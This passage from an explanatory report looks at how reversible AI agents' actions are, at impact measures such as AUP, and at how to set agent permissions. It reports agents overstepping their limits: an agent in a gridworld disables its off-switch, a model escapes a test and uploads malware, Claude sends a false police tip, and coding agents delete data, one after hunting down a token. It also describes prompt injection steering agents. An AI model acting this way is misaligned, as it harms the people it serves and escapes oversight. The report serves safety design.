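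where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for its real task, λ sets the degree of caution, and Scale(s) keeps the result independent of the units in which the goals pay. If each extra goal pays 1 for reaching one particular state, the measure comes close to relative reachability.

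The designers don't need to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues drew the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, apparently because an action that makes one goal unachievable tends to do the same to many others. For example, a crate stuck in a corner blocks any goal that needs it elsewhere.

AUP and relative reachability disagreed in a gridworld with an off-switch. The agent is heading for a goal, but it shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose one of the extra goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running. With the paper's discount of 0.996, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and shutdown is worth 0.

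Disabling the switch therefore changes the value of this goal by 250, and AUP penalises the change. Relative reachability penalises only losses. An agent that has shut down can reach nothing, so disabling the switch increases what it can reach and incurs no penalty. In the experiment, the agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, and the agent with the full version of AUP let the shutdown happen.

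A simpler version of AUP failed this test because it compared disabling the switch with waiting for a single step. After one step of waiting, the agent could still disable the switch, so this version compared 250 with 249 and gave a penalty of only 1. The successful version looked nine steps ahead.

The disagreement comes from how the measures treat gains and has little to do with the choice between states and goals. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with the inaction baseline and found that, under either one, the agent disables the switch if the measure counts only losses and leaves it alone if the measure counts all changes. But counting gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

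The off-switch matters for permissions because both measures calculate what the agent could still do, and people may have to recover without its help. Suppose an agent with administrator rights removes everyone else's access to a server. The agent could restore access in one step, so a measure of what it can still reach would show almost no change. But if the agent were at fault, the staff would have to carry out the recovery, and they may need days to get back in. A recovery time used to set permissions therefore has to assume that the agent won't help.

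*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends AUP beyond gridworlds to language-model agents. It keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the values Qᵢ with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

### Estimates learned from experience

Computing relative reachability exactly requires the distance between every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds. A database record with 20 yes-or-no fields already has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Other researchers therefore had agents learn to estimate reversibility.

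*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained with two policies, or ways of behaving: one to do the task and one to put everything back afterwards. Before the agent takes an action, the reset policy estimates how well it could return from the result. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent abandons the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset is worth 1 and a failed one 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed, which is the probability the recovery rule needs.

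In a gridworld with squares that the agent could enter but not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a person would have had to intervene by 78%. The agent needed no more steps to learn the task. In a simulation where a robot could push a puck out of its own reach, the method halved the usual number of interventions, though the robot learned the task somewhat more slowly.

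An untrained reset policy gives unreliable estimates, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several and compared them. A cautious agent can stop if even one estimate falls below the threshold. They had no direct test for an irreversible state, so they treated a state as irreversible once the reset policy had failed a set number of times. Like the recovery drills an organisation might run, this shows only what a particular method can restore, and a better method might succeed where it failed. Practice also requires somewhere safe to do it, since an office can't email payroll files to outsiders to test whether it can recover them.

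*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) avoids practice runs by using the order of events. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible action probably lies between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025), which adds rollback to the method, sets out the calculation. For an action that leads from state s to state s′, it estimates

ψ = (pairs in which s′ comes after s) / (all pairs of s and s′)

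from recorded runs. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, so ψ = 1. A lamp is on before it is off about as often as the reverse, so ψ is close to 0.5 and the action looks reversible. Nobody has to label any examples, and the method can recognise reversals that take some effort. One case in the 2021 work is a push in the puzzle game Sokoban that takes at least 17 moves to undo.

The estimate depends on which events were recorded. If a company has never restored a deleted file, "deleted" always follows "present" in its logs and ψ = 1, even if a backup could restore the file in minutes. A customer's account that alternates between charged and refunded gives a ψ of about 0.5, even if every refund costs the shop a fee.

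Later researchers applied such estimates to states as well as actions. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a trained classifier to check whether its current state is already irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether models can recognise such states in pictures of simulated robot tasks. When asked directly, Qwen2-VL, a model that can interpret images, gave answers with almost no predictive value. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features was highly accurate, but such classifiers failed on structurally different tasks. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, and a stronger model might answer better.

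A related measure, empowerment, is the degree of control an agent has over future states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies it to language models that move boxes in a gridworld and browse the web. Empowerment tracks the agents' average performance across many goals in these settings, and it falls sharply when an agent can't reason in writing before acting. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fall in empowerment is a poor test for side effects, because an agent's empowerment can stay the same if it destroys one option and creates another. For example, the test could miss the deletion of a customer's records if the agent also created an empty table.

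### Tools with declared effects

A language-model agent acts through named tools, so people can describe in advance what each tool does instead of learning it from experience. For example, Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into declared classes from R0 to R4.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models in a simulated office. Every tool there has a label, hidden from the model by default, that classes its effect as computing, reading, writing or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive, because the recipients have read it. The models had to ask the user before any destructive call. Training raised the task success of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. The habit of asking first carried over less well. Models that had not seen the effect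 labels tied the habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. An organisation can't yet count on a small model to apply such labels, so it needs a check outside the model.

POLAR is a check of this kind. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a way to undo each tool call before the call runs, and refuses the call if it finds none that is good enough. A person first describes every tool that changes something, using five types of relation:

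| Relation | Example | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool restores the old value | w |
| Reversible within a limit | The same tool can change a booking's baggage back | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | A second flight change, for a difference in fare | w × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | Using up a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External effect | Sending a message to someone outside | 0 |

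The weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses how confident the person is in the description, and the loss is a fraction set in advance for each kind of cost. POLAR assembles a sequence of undo steps and gives the whole plan the score of its weakest step:

φ(plan) = min φ(step)

The call goes ahead only if the plan scores at least 0.80.

When the travel company's agent releases the seat hold, the full deposit comes back, so this step might score 1. Cancelling the £300 hotel costs £40, a loss of 13%, and with a confidence of 0.95 this step scores 0.95 × 0.87 = 0.83. The two bookings together score 0.83 and pass. The confirmation email scores 0, and so does any plan that includes it. POLAR also reports the weakest step, so the company can see that the email is the obstacle.

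The score combines the fee with the person's confidence in the tool's description. If the person were only 90% confident in the description of the hotel tool, the step would score 0.78 and fail, although the fee is the same. The scores are also less finely graded in practice than the formula allows. Across 979 approved plans, Kang and colleagues found only four values: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81.

Scoring a plan by its weakest step captures something an average misses, which is that nine perfect undo steps don't make up for a tenth that is impossible. Relative reachability averages over all states, so losing one vital state among a million barely changes the score unless that state gets extra weight, an improvement Krakovna and colleagues suggest.

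The weakest step's score doesn't reflect quantity, however. An agent that books 200 hotels still scores 0.83, although cancelling them all would cost £8,000. POLAR also adds up the losses in each plan, but uses the total only to choose between plans that have already passed.

### What POLAR's test measured

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without POLAR. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task:

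| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, shop | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

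The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Most of the clear gains were for weaker models on airline tasks, while the two strongest models did worse with POLAR in nearly every combination. All six models are small or inexpensive by the standards of late 2026, so the stronger models' results are discouraging for anyone who would use POLAR with a leading model.

The gains may not come from the search for undo steps. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues switched off every relation except exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes can score better by making fewer changes.

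Refusing changes does more harm when customers have asked for them. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which it classed as external effects. These are ordinary requests, and blocking them is the most likely reason for the large losses there.

These results don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. The reward measures whether the agent completed its task, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. An agent could earn a lower reward because POLAR blocked a useful action, or a higher one even if POLAR prevented no serious mistake. POLAR also never carries out its undo plans, so a plan that passes its check could still fail when executed. If the person describing the tools overlooks an irreversible effect, POLAR may approve a call that causes it.

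### From steps to hours

A graded score is useful for permissions because it separates a slow recovery from an impossible one. But step counts give the wrong scale, because they don't measure how long recovery takes. Cancelling the trip takes two tool calls, which gives a reachability of 0.98 at a discount of 0.99 per step, but the refunds take five days. Reversing 100 edits to a file one at a time scores only 0.37, although a program could do it in seconds.

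An organisation could count hours instead of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a recovery that takes five days scores 0.30 and one that takes a few seconds scores almost exactly 1, which puts the two in the right order. Krakovna and colleagues note that even then the measure covers only time, and that a quick recovery can have other drawbacks. The money spent and the residue left behind would need separate limits.

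Graded scores can also be used in a rule that still depends on likelihood. In *CASEL* (2026), a system for agents that use tools over long tasks, an action's reversibility class determines which safeguards are available. For example, the agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox, but not an irreversible commitment. An action may run directly if the estimated chance of an error multiplied by its severity is low enough. An irreversible action can therefore go ahead unsupervised, which the recovery rule would not allow.

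Waghmare and Sufi don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime. Reachability also leaves out that interval, because it counts the steps back from the moment the agent has acted, as if recovery could begin at once. When the agent merged the two J. Smith records, 25 hours passed before anyone knew the merge needed to be undone.

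## Actions that resist any undo

POLAR gives a score of zero both to an email sent outside the company and to a single-use certificate that a customer has spent. The two are irreversible for different reasons, and the reason determines what the company can still do. An action can't be undone once somebody has learned something, the money or property belongs to someone else, the only copy is gone, a body or a material has changed, or other people have acted on what the agent did. Several of these reasons can apply to the same action.

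A registry of 536 MCP tools by Waghmare and Sufi gives a rough idea of how common irreversible actions are. Of the 203 tools that change something, it labels 115 (57%) as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, 67 ended up in a stricter class than the registry's and six in a milder one. The 57% figure is far higher than the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic judged irreversible, partly because the registry counts tools that agents may seldom call, and partly because it classifies each tool by the worst thing the tool can do.

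### Disclosure

If an agent posts a password in a public chat, somebody can change it in a minute, and the old one stops working. But a stranger who used the old password in the meantime still knows whatever they read. If the agent posts the office's payroll file, there is nothing to replace, because the staff can't change what they earned last year.

Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. An organisation using their scheme can lower the class of other actions by documenting a backup, but not the class of a disclosure.

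In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that also contained the surnames, initials and roles of all 9,483 of its officers and staff. The website that published it took it down within about three hours. Less than a week later the chief constable said that dissident republicans, who have attacked police officers, had the list. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the force £750,000, but the fine did not undo any of the disclosure.

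Email recall is the best-known attempt to take back a disclosure. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives an average success rate of 40% for the older version of its recall feature and over 90% for the replacement. The older version depended on the recipient's copy of Outlook and couldn't recall an opened message. The new one deletes the message from the mailbox on Microsoft's servers, whether or not anyone has read it. Microsoft told a reader that the 40% came from tens of millions of recalls, and the newer figure from several months of use by its own employees. In another reply, Microsoft put the success rate at 98% of millions of recalled messages a day.

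A recall counts as successful if the message disappears from the mailbox, so the figures don't show how many recipients had already read it. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* notes that recall doesn't remove copies a recipient has forwarded by hand, and that a recalled message still turns up in legal searches if the mailbox is under a litigation hold. If a recall can't go through at once, the system keeps trying for 24 hours. Messages can be recalled for up to a year by default, and administrators can set that limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*.

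The high success rate also applies almost entirely to mail between colleagues, because recall has traditionally worked only within an organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) extends it to other organisations that have put the sender's organisation on an allow-list. The rollout was due to begin in mid-August 2026, according to AdminDroid, which sells administration software for Microsoft's services. Two firms that work together every day might set this up, but an outsider who receives the payroll file by mistake almost certainly won't have done so.

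Publishing something exposes it to people the publisher can't identify. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that a Claude model that had reached the open internet during a cybersecurity test uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Removing the malware prevented further downloads but did nothing for the 15 systems that had already run it.

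### Payments

Once a payment has arrived, the money is in an account that the payer doesn't control. Getting it back requires the recipient's consent or somebody with the power to overrule the recipient. Payment systems differ mainly in whether such a person exists and how long they have. The main American rules are:

| Payment | Who can reverse it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback that the seller can contest | Usually 120 days |
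| Bank debit from a consumer's account | The consumer's bank, if the consumer did not authorise it | 60 days |
| Bank debit from a business account | The business's bank, if the business did not authorise it | 2 banking days |
| Wire transfer | The recipient, or a court | No right to reverse it |
| Instant payment | The recipient, or a court | No right to reverse it |
| Bitcoin transfer | The recipient | No right to reverse it |

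Visa and Mastercard set the rules for cards, and Nacha sets them for US bank debits. Nacha also gives a company five banking days to reverse one of its own payments or debits if it paid or charged the wrong person, used the wrong amount or sent the transaction twice. The Federal Reserve treats payments through its wire and instant services as final once they reach the receiving bank. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can refuse.

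A chargeback needs a recognised ground, such as fraud, a duplicate charge or goods that never arrived. If a company's agent orders 100 chairs instead of ten and all 100 arrive, the company has no such ground and depends on the seller's returns policy. The card rules also favour the person who was charged. Customers can dispute an overcharge by a shop's agent for months, but if the agent refunds too much, the shop has to ask customers to return the money.

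A mistaken wire transfer can take years to recover if the dispute goes to court. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them about $894 million, most of it Citibank's own money. Three people had approved the payment. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back, but a group of lenders kept about $500 million. A federal court ruled in February 2021 that they were entitled to it, and an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

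A public blockchain such as Bitcoin has no operator that can order a refund. Users usually regard a Bitcoin payment as settled after about an hour, because by then rewriting the record would take an impractical amount of computing power. A rare reversal took place on another blockchain, Ethereum, in 2016, after an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. In that time, most of the network agreed to change the shared software and move the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Those who objected continued the original record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Without the enforced wait, the attacker could have sold the ether before anyone agreed on a remedy.

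### Trades that stood: Knight Capital

A stock exchange can cancel a trade, but it rarely does, because the other party may already have acted on it. Someone who sells shares at 10:00 may have spent the proceeds on other shares by 10:05. Cancelling the sale would return the unwanted shares and leave the seller unable to pay for the new ones.

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital started using new trading software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. This reactivated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began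 sending unwanted orders too.

Exchange rules allowed trades to be cancelled only if their prices were "clearly erroneous". In an incident that affected 20 or more stocks, this meant at least 30% away from a reference price. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks. The remaining trades stood, although nobody doubted that Knight had made them by mistake.

Knight therefore had to compensate with new trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it unwound both positions at whatever price the market offered. It lost more than $460 million, roughly 7% of the positions, or $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

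Knight's loss, like the harm from Atlassian's deleted sites, came from the scale of the mistake. Knight could have reversed a single mistaken trade in a large company's shares at very little cost.

### Destruction of the only copy

An agent with wide permissions can delete data along with its backups, as some agents have done with databases. Deleting an encryption key is a less obvious way to lose both. A typical key is 32 bytes long, but without it, every file encrypted with it is permanently unreadable, including any backups that used the same key, even though the files are still on disk.

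Cloud providers therefore delay the deletion of keys. They are less consistent about other resources, as their documentation shows:

| Resource | Delay before permanent deletion |
|---|---|
| Encryption key in Amazon's key service | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default |
| Key in Microsoft's Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default |
| Whole project in Google Cloud | About 30 days, but some contents may go sooner |
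| File in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default; the customer can turn this off |
| File in Amazon's S3 storage, without versioning | None |

Amazon's waiting period also helps people notice the mistake. A key scheduled for deletion stops working immediately, so programs that need it begin to fail while somebody can still cancel the deletion. This works for a customer database that programs read every minute, but if the key protects an archive that an accountant opens once a year, the 30 days will probably pass without a failure.

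A delay is also useless if the agent can skip it. In Azure Key Vault, anyone with the right permission can permanently remove a deleted key during its waiting period unless an administrator has turned on purge protection. In S3, versioning keeps the old file after an ordinary delete, but a user with broader permissions can delete the old version too.

In May 2024 Google's software deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, with no waiting period. Google's staff had left a setting blank when they created the system a year earlier, which gave it a fixed one-year term, and the software deleted it when the term ended. Because no customer had requested the deletion, UniSuper received no warning. Its more than 600,000 members couldn't use their online accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered because it had backups elsewhere, including some with a different provider.

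### Physical acts

Agents that control machines can make changes that can't be undone from a log. Some of these are cheap to put right. If a workshop's agent cuts a plank too short, nobody can lengthen it, but a new one costs £20 and arrives the next day. The cut isn't irreversible in the sense used here, because replacing the plank returns the workshop to an acceptable state. Cutting the lid of an antique chest too short would be irreversible, because no replacement would be acceptable.

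The time available to undo a drug's effects depends on how it acts in the body. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville overrode the safeguards of a computerised medicine cabinet and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, instead of a sedative. The patient received the injection before a scan, was left unattended, stopped breathing and died. Doctors can reverse vecuronium with another drug and keep a patient breathing with a ventilator in the meantime, but brain damage begins within minutes without oxygen, and nobody noticed in time to treat the patient.

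A vehicle's attempt to reach a safe state can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered toward the kerb, which is normally sensible after a minor crash, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Driving the car back to its original spot would not have undone her injuries.

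### Other people's reliance

An agent's message or decision may be easy to withdraw even when what people did because of it is hard to undo. Missed deadlines are the clearest example. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge had given a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal, although the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed on the sixteenth day. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the appeal was too late, even though he had relied on the judge's order. An agent that enters the wrong date in a lawyer's calendar can cause the same loss, and correcting the calendar after the deadline won't help. Some deadlines do have a remedy, such as a grace period with a surcharge, so the undo window depends on the rules for each deadline.

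A rejected job applicant loses an opportunity that soon goes to someone else. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. The case came to light after one applicant submitted the same application twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger person. The company agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023, three years after the rejections, and by then any applicant who still wanted such work had lost three years of it.

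A false report to an authority can lead officials to act against someone who does not know the report exists. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the submission, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described a sighting near the street named on the page.

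The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A false tip deletes nothing and costs nothing to send, so a rule against destructive submissions doesn't clearly cover it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

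Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

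The impact was small because of the spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control, and the police have not explained why it caught the tip. If the tip had reached a detective in July, the police could have questioned people or neglected a better lead during the 81 days before a correction in October. Telling the police to ignore the tip would have been easy at any time, but only somebody who knew about the tip could have done it.

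A company can't correct a statement if it doesn't know its agent made it. Ding and colleagues want an agent's outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, to remain traceable to the internal records that authorised them. A log of every form an agent submits, with the recipient's address, would at least show whom to contact.

### Making an irreversible action wait

Atomix holds an email until the agent's task is settled. A company can also hold many irreversible actions for a fixed time, which leaves time to cancel them. Gmail's "Undo Send" feature holds each message for up to 30 seconds, and a rule in desktop Outlook can hold messages for up to two hours.

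The delay helps only with mistakes that somebody notices before it ends. Suppose an office's staff notice 60% of wrong emails within half an hour and 70% within a day. A half-hour hold stops 60% of the wrong emails. Extending it to a day stops another 10%, but every customer then waits a day for a reply. If nobody looks at the queue, even a long hold may achieve nothing. Anthropic would have needed to hold the Philadelphia tip for more than 72 days to stop it, whereas a reviewer who checked each form before submission could have stopped it in seconds.

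There are several ways to delay a payment. A hotel or car rental firm can place a hold on a customer's card, which reserves the money without taking it, and release the hold if plans change. The customer can't spend that money in the meantime. In escrow, a third party charges a fee to keep the buyer's money until the goods arrive, and the seller has to wait for payment. Escrow protects against a seller who doesn't deliver, but not against every error by the AI agent. If the agent orders the wrong chairs and the seller delivers them, the third party still pays the seller. A company can also hold its agent's outgoing wires until a fixed time each afternoon, so that somebody can compare them with the invoices first. This delays payments by up to a day and sometimes leads to a late-payment charge.

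Soft deletion does not delay anyone's work, since the file disappears from view at once. But it takes extra storage and keeps data that somebody wanted gone. A thief can steal a customer's records from the recycle bin as well as from the live database, and data protection law may require a company to erase them without undue delay. A 90-day recovery window suits an engineering archive better than a list of patients who have asked a clinic to delete their details.

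When an action affects many people, a company can release it in stages. An agent emailing a price announcement to 50,000 customers can send 500 emails, wait an hour, send 5,000, wait another hour and then send the rest. If somebody spots a wrong price in the first hour, 500 people have seen it instead of 50,000. The last customers receive the announcement two hours late. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines, and people had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike later introduced staged release for updates of that type.

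Staging limits the number of people affected, but those in the first batch still feel the full effect. It would not have helped with the payroll email, where one recipient was enough to cause harm. Some actions also can't be delayed. A patient in cardiac arrest needs adrenaline immediately, and a trading firm that holds each order for ten minutes will probably miss the price it wanted. For these actions, a company can instead limit the size of the dose or order.

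The table lists what remains possible after each kind of action if nobody has arranged a delay beforehand, except where the provider builds one in:

| Action | Remedy | Undo window | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a password | Change it | Until somebody uses it | Anything a stranger read with it |
| Emailing a colleague | Recall the message | A year by default in Microsoft's service | What the colleague read, and forwarded copies |
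| Emailing an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | None in most cases | The outsider's knowledge |
| Paying by card | Chargeback, on recognised grounds | Usually 120 days | The money, if the seller wins the dispute |
| Sending a wire or instant payment | Ask for it back, then sue | None | Legal costs and any money not returned |
| Trading shares | Make the opposite trade | None, except at extreme prices | The difference in price |
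| Deleting an encryption key at Amazon | Cancel the deletion | 7 to 30 days | Failed operations in the meantime |
| Deleting an unversioned file in S3 | Restore a separate backup | None | Changes made since the backup |
| Giving the wrong drug | Antidote or life support | Minutes to hours, depending on the drug | Any injury |
| Missing a legal deadline | Apply for an extension or use a grace period | Set by law, sometimes none | The lost right |
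| Rejecting an applicant | Reconsider the application | Until someone else has the job | Lost pay and experience |
| Sending a false report to an authority | Send a correction | Until officials act on the report | Wasted work, and harm to anyone they suspected |

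## The worst permitted action

A single payment or deletion may have a known remedy, but an agent can carry out hundreds of actions in a row, and the recovery rule has to cover all of them. It compares the limit K with the worst permitted action, which is the sequence of actions with the highest recovery cost among all those the agent's credentials allow. In symbols,

W = max C(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where C is the recovery cost of the whole sequence, and the maximum is over every sequence the agent could complete before somebody stops it. A sequence can consist of one action. If K sets separate limits for time, money and residue, the organisation needs the worst sequence for each, because the slowest damage to repair may not be the most expensive.

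The agent's credentials allow an action if the system that receives the request would accept it. Telling the agent not to do something doesn't remove it from the list of allowed actions, because nothing enforces the instruction.

The credentials also include any that the agent can find. An organisation can start with the ones it gave the agent, add every password, key and token the agent could read with them, and repeat until it finds nothing new. Suppose a coding agent can read a project folder. A settings file there contains the password to the customer database, and the database contains a key to the company's email service. The agent can then email every customer, although nobody gave it an email tool.

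The agent's permitted actions also include its attempts at repair, since it makes them with the same credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent, trying to undo an error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

### Why checking tools one by one falls short

An organisation that reviews each tool separately finds the longest recovery time of any single action. That time can't be longer than W, because a single action is also a sequence, but it can be much shorter.

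One reason is that actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose the shop's agent can read customers' addresses and edit the product descriptions on the shop's website. Reading an address changes nothing, and the website keeps old versions, so a clerk can restore a description in a minute. Both tools therefore pass a one-hour limit on recovery time. But the agent could copy the addresses into a product description. People might read or save the addresses before a clerk restored the old text, and if the shop can't accept that disclosure, no recovery is possible.

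An agent can also repeat small actions very quickly. If the agent issues a £40 refund every two seconds and the shop checks its accounts once a day, the agent could pay out about £1.7 million before anyone looks. W therefore depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to notice.

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) relays the developer's explanation in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The agent's task was to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project for testing changes. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the live project's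 files. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

The script deleted about 540 files a second, so if the developer had stopped it after ten seconds, about 5,400 files would have been gone. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the Reddit post no longer exists.

An agent's ordinary error rate also no longer predicts the risk when an outsider can choose the action by putting instructions in a web page or an email. The office agent attaches the payroll file to one email in 100,000 by accident, but an outsider who wants the file can keep asking for it in different ways. If the agent follows 1% of these messages and the outsider sends 300, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, provided the attempts are independent.

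An outsider who plants instructions in text that an agent reads chooses what to ask for, and will want something valuable, such as the payroll file. Hostile text therefore steers the agent towards the most harmful actions its credentials allow. A review that considers each tool separately is likely to miss this because reading an email looks harmless on its own.

Finally, the credential that lets an agent delete data may also let it delete the backup. Developers usually restore deleted files from the project's Git history, but Git keeps that history in a folder inside the project, and the September script reached it. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer had no current copy on another server. A reviewer who assumed the Git history would survive would have estimated the recovery time in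 seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was working in a test version of the service when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

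Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's systems accepted it. Crane writes that customers can't restrict Railway's tokens to particular operations or environments. But Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. By either account, a token that PocketOS made for one small job could delete its live database.

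They also describe different outcomes, mainly because they wrote at different times. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. It keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failures, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back.

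PocketOS was lucky to have that copy, because it couldn't have counted on one. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention offsite backups. A company that sets an agent's permissions should therefore count only the recovery methods its suppliers have committed to.

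The offsite backups also don't cover every kind of deletion. A third customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command run inside the database had deleted data but left the volume intact. Nothing suggests an agent was involved. The customer cited Railway's post about PocketOS, dating it to 29 April, and asked for the same kind of recovery. According to the accepted answer on Railway's forum, the safeguards apply to the deletion of a volume but not to commands inside a working database. An agent with only the database password would have had narrower access than the one at PocketOS, but it could have done damage that was harder to repair.

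Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Railway has since extended this to deletions requested by programs, and it now delays deleting the backups too.

### Test copies that led to live data

The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, and Claude Code was clearing out an old test copy. Two other databases were lost in similar circumstances.

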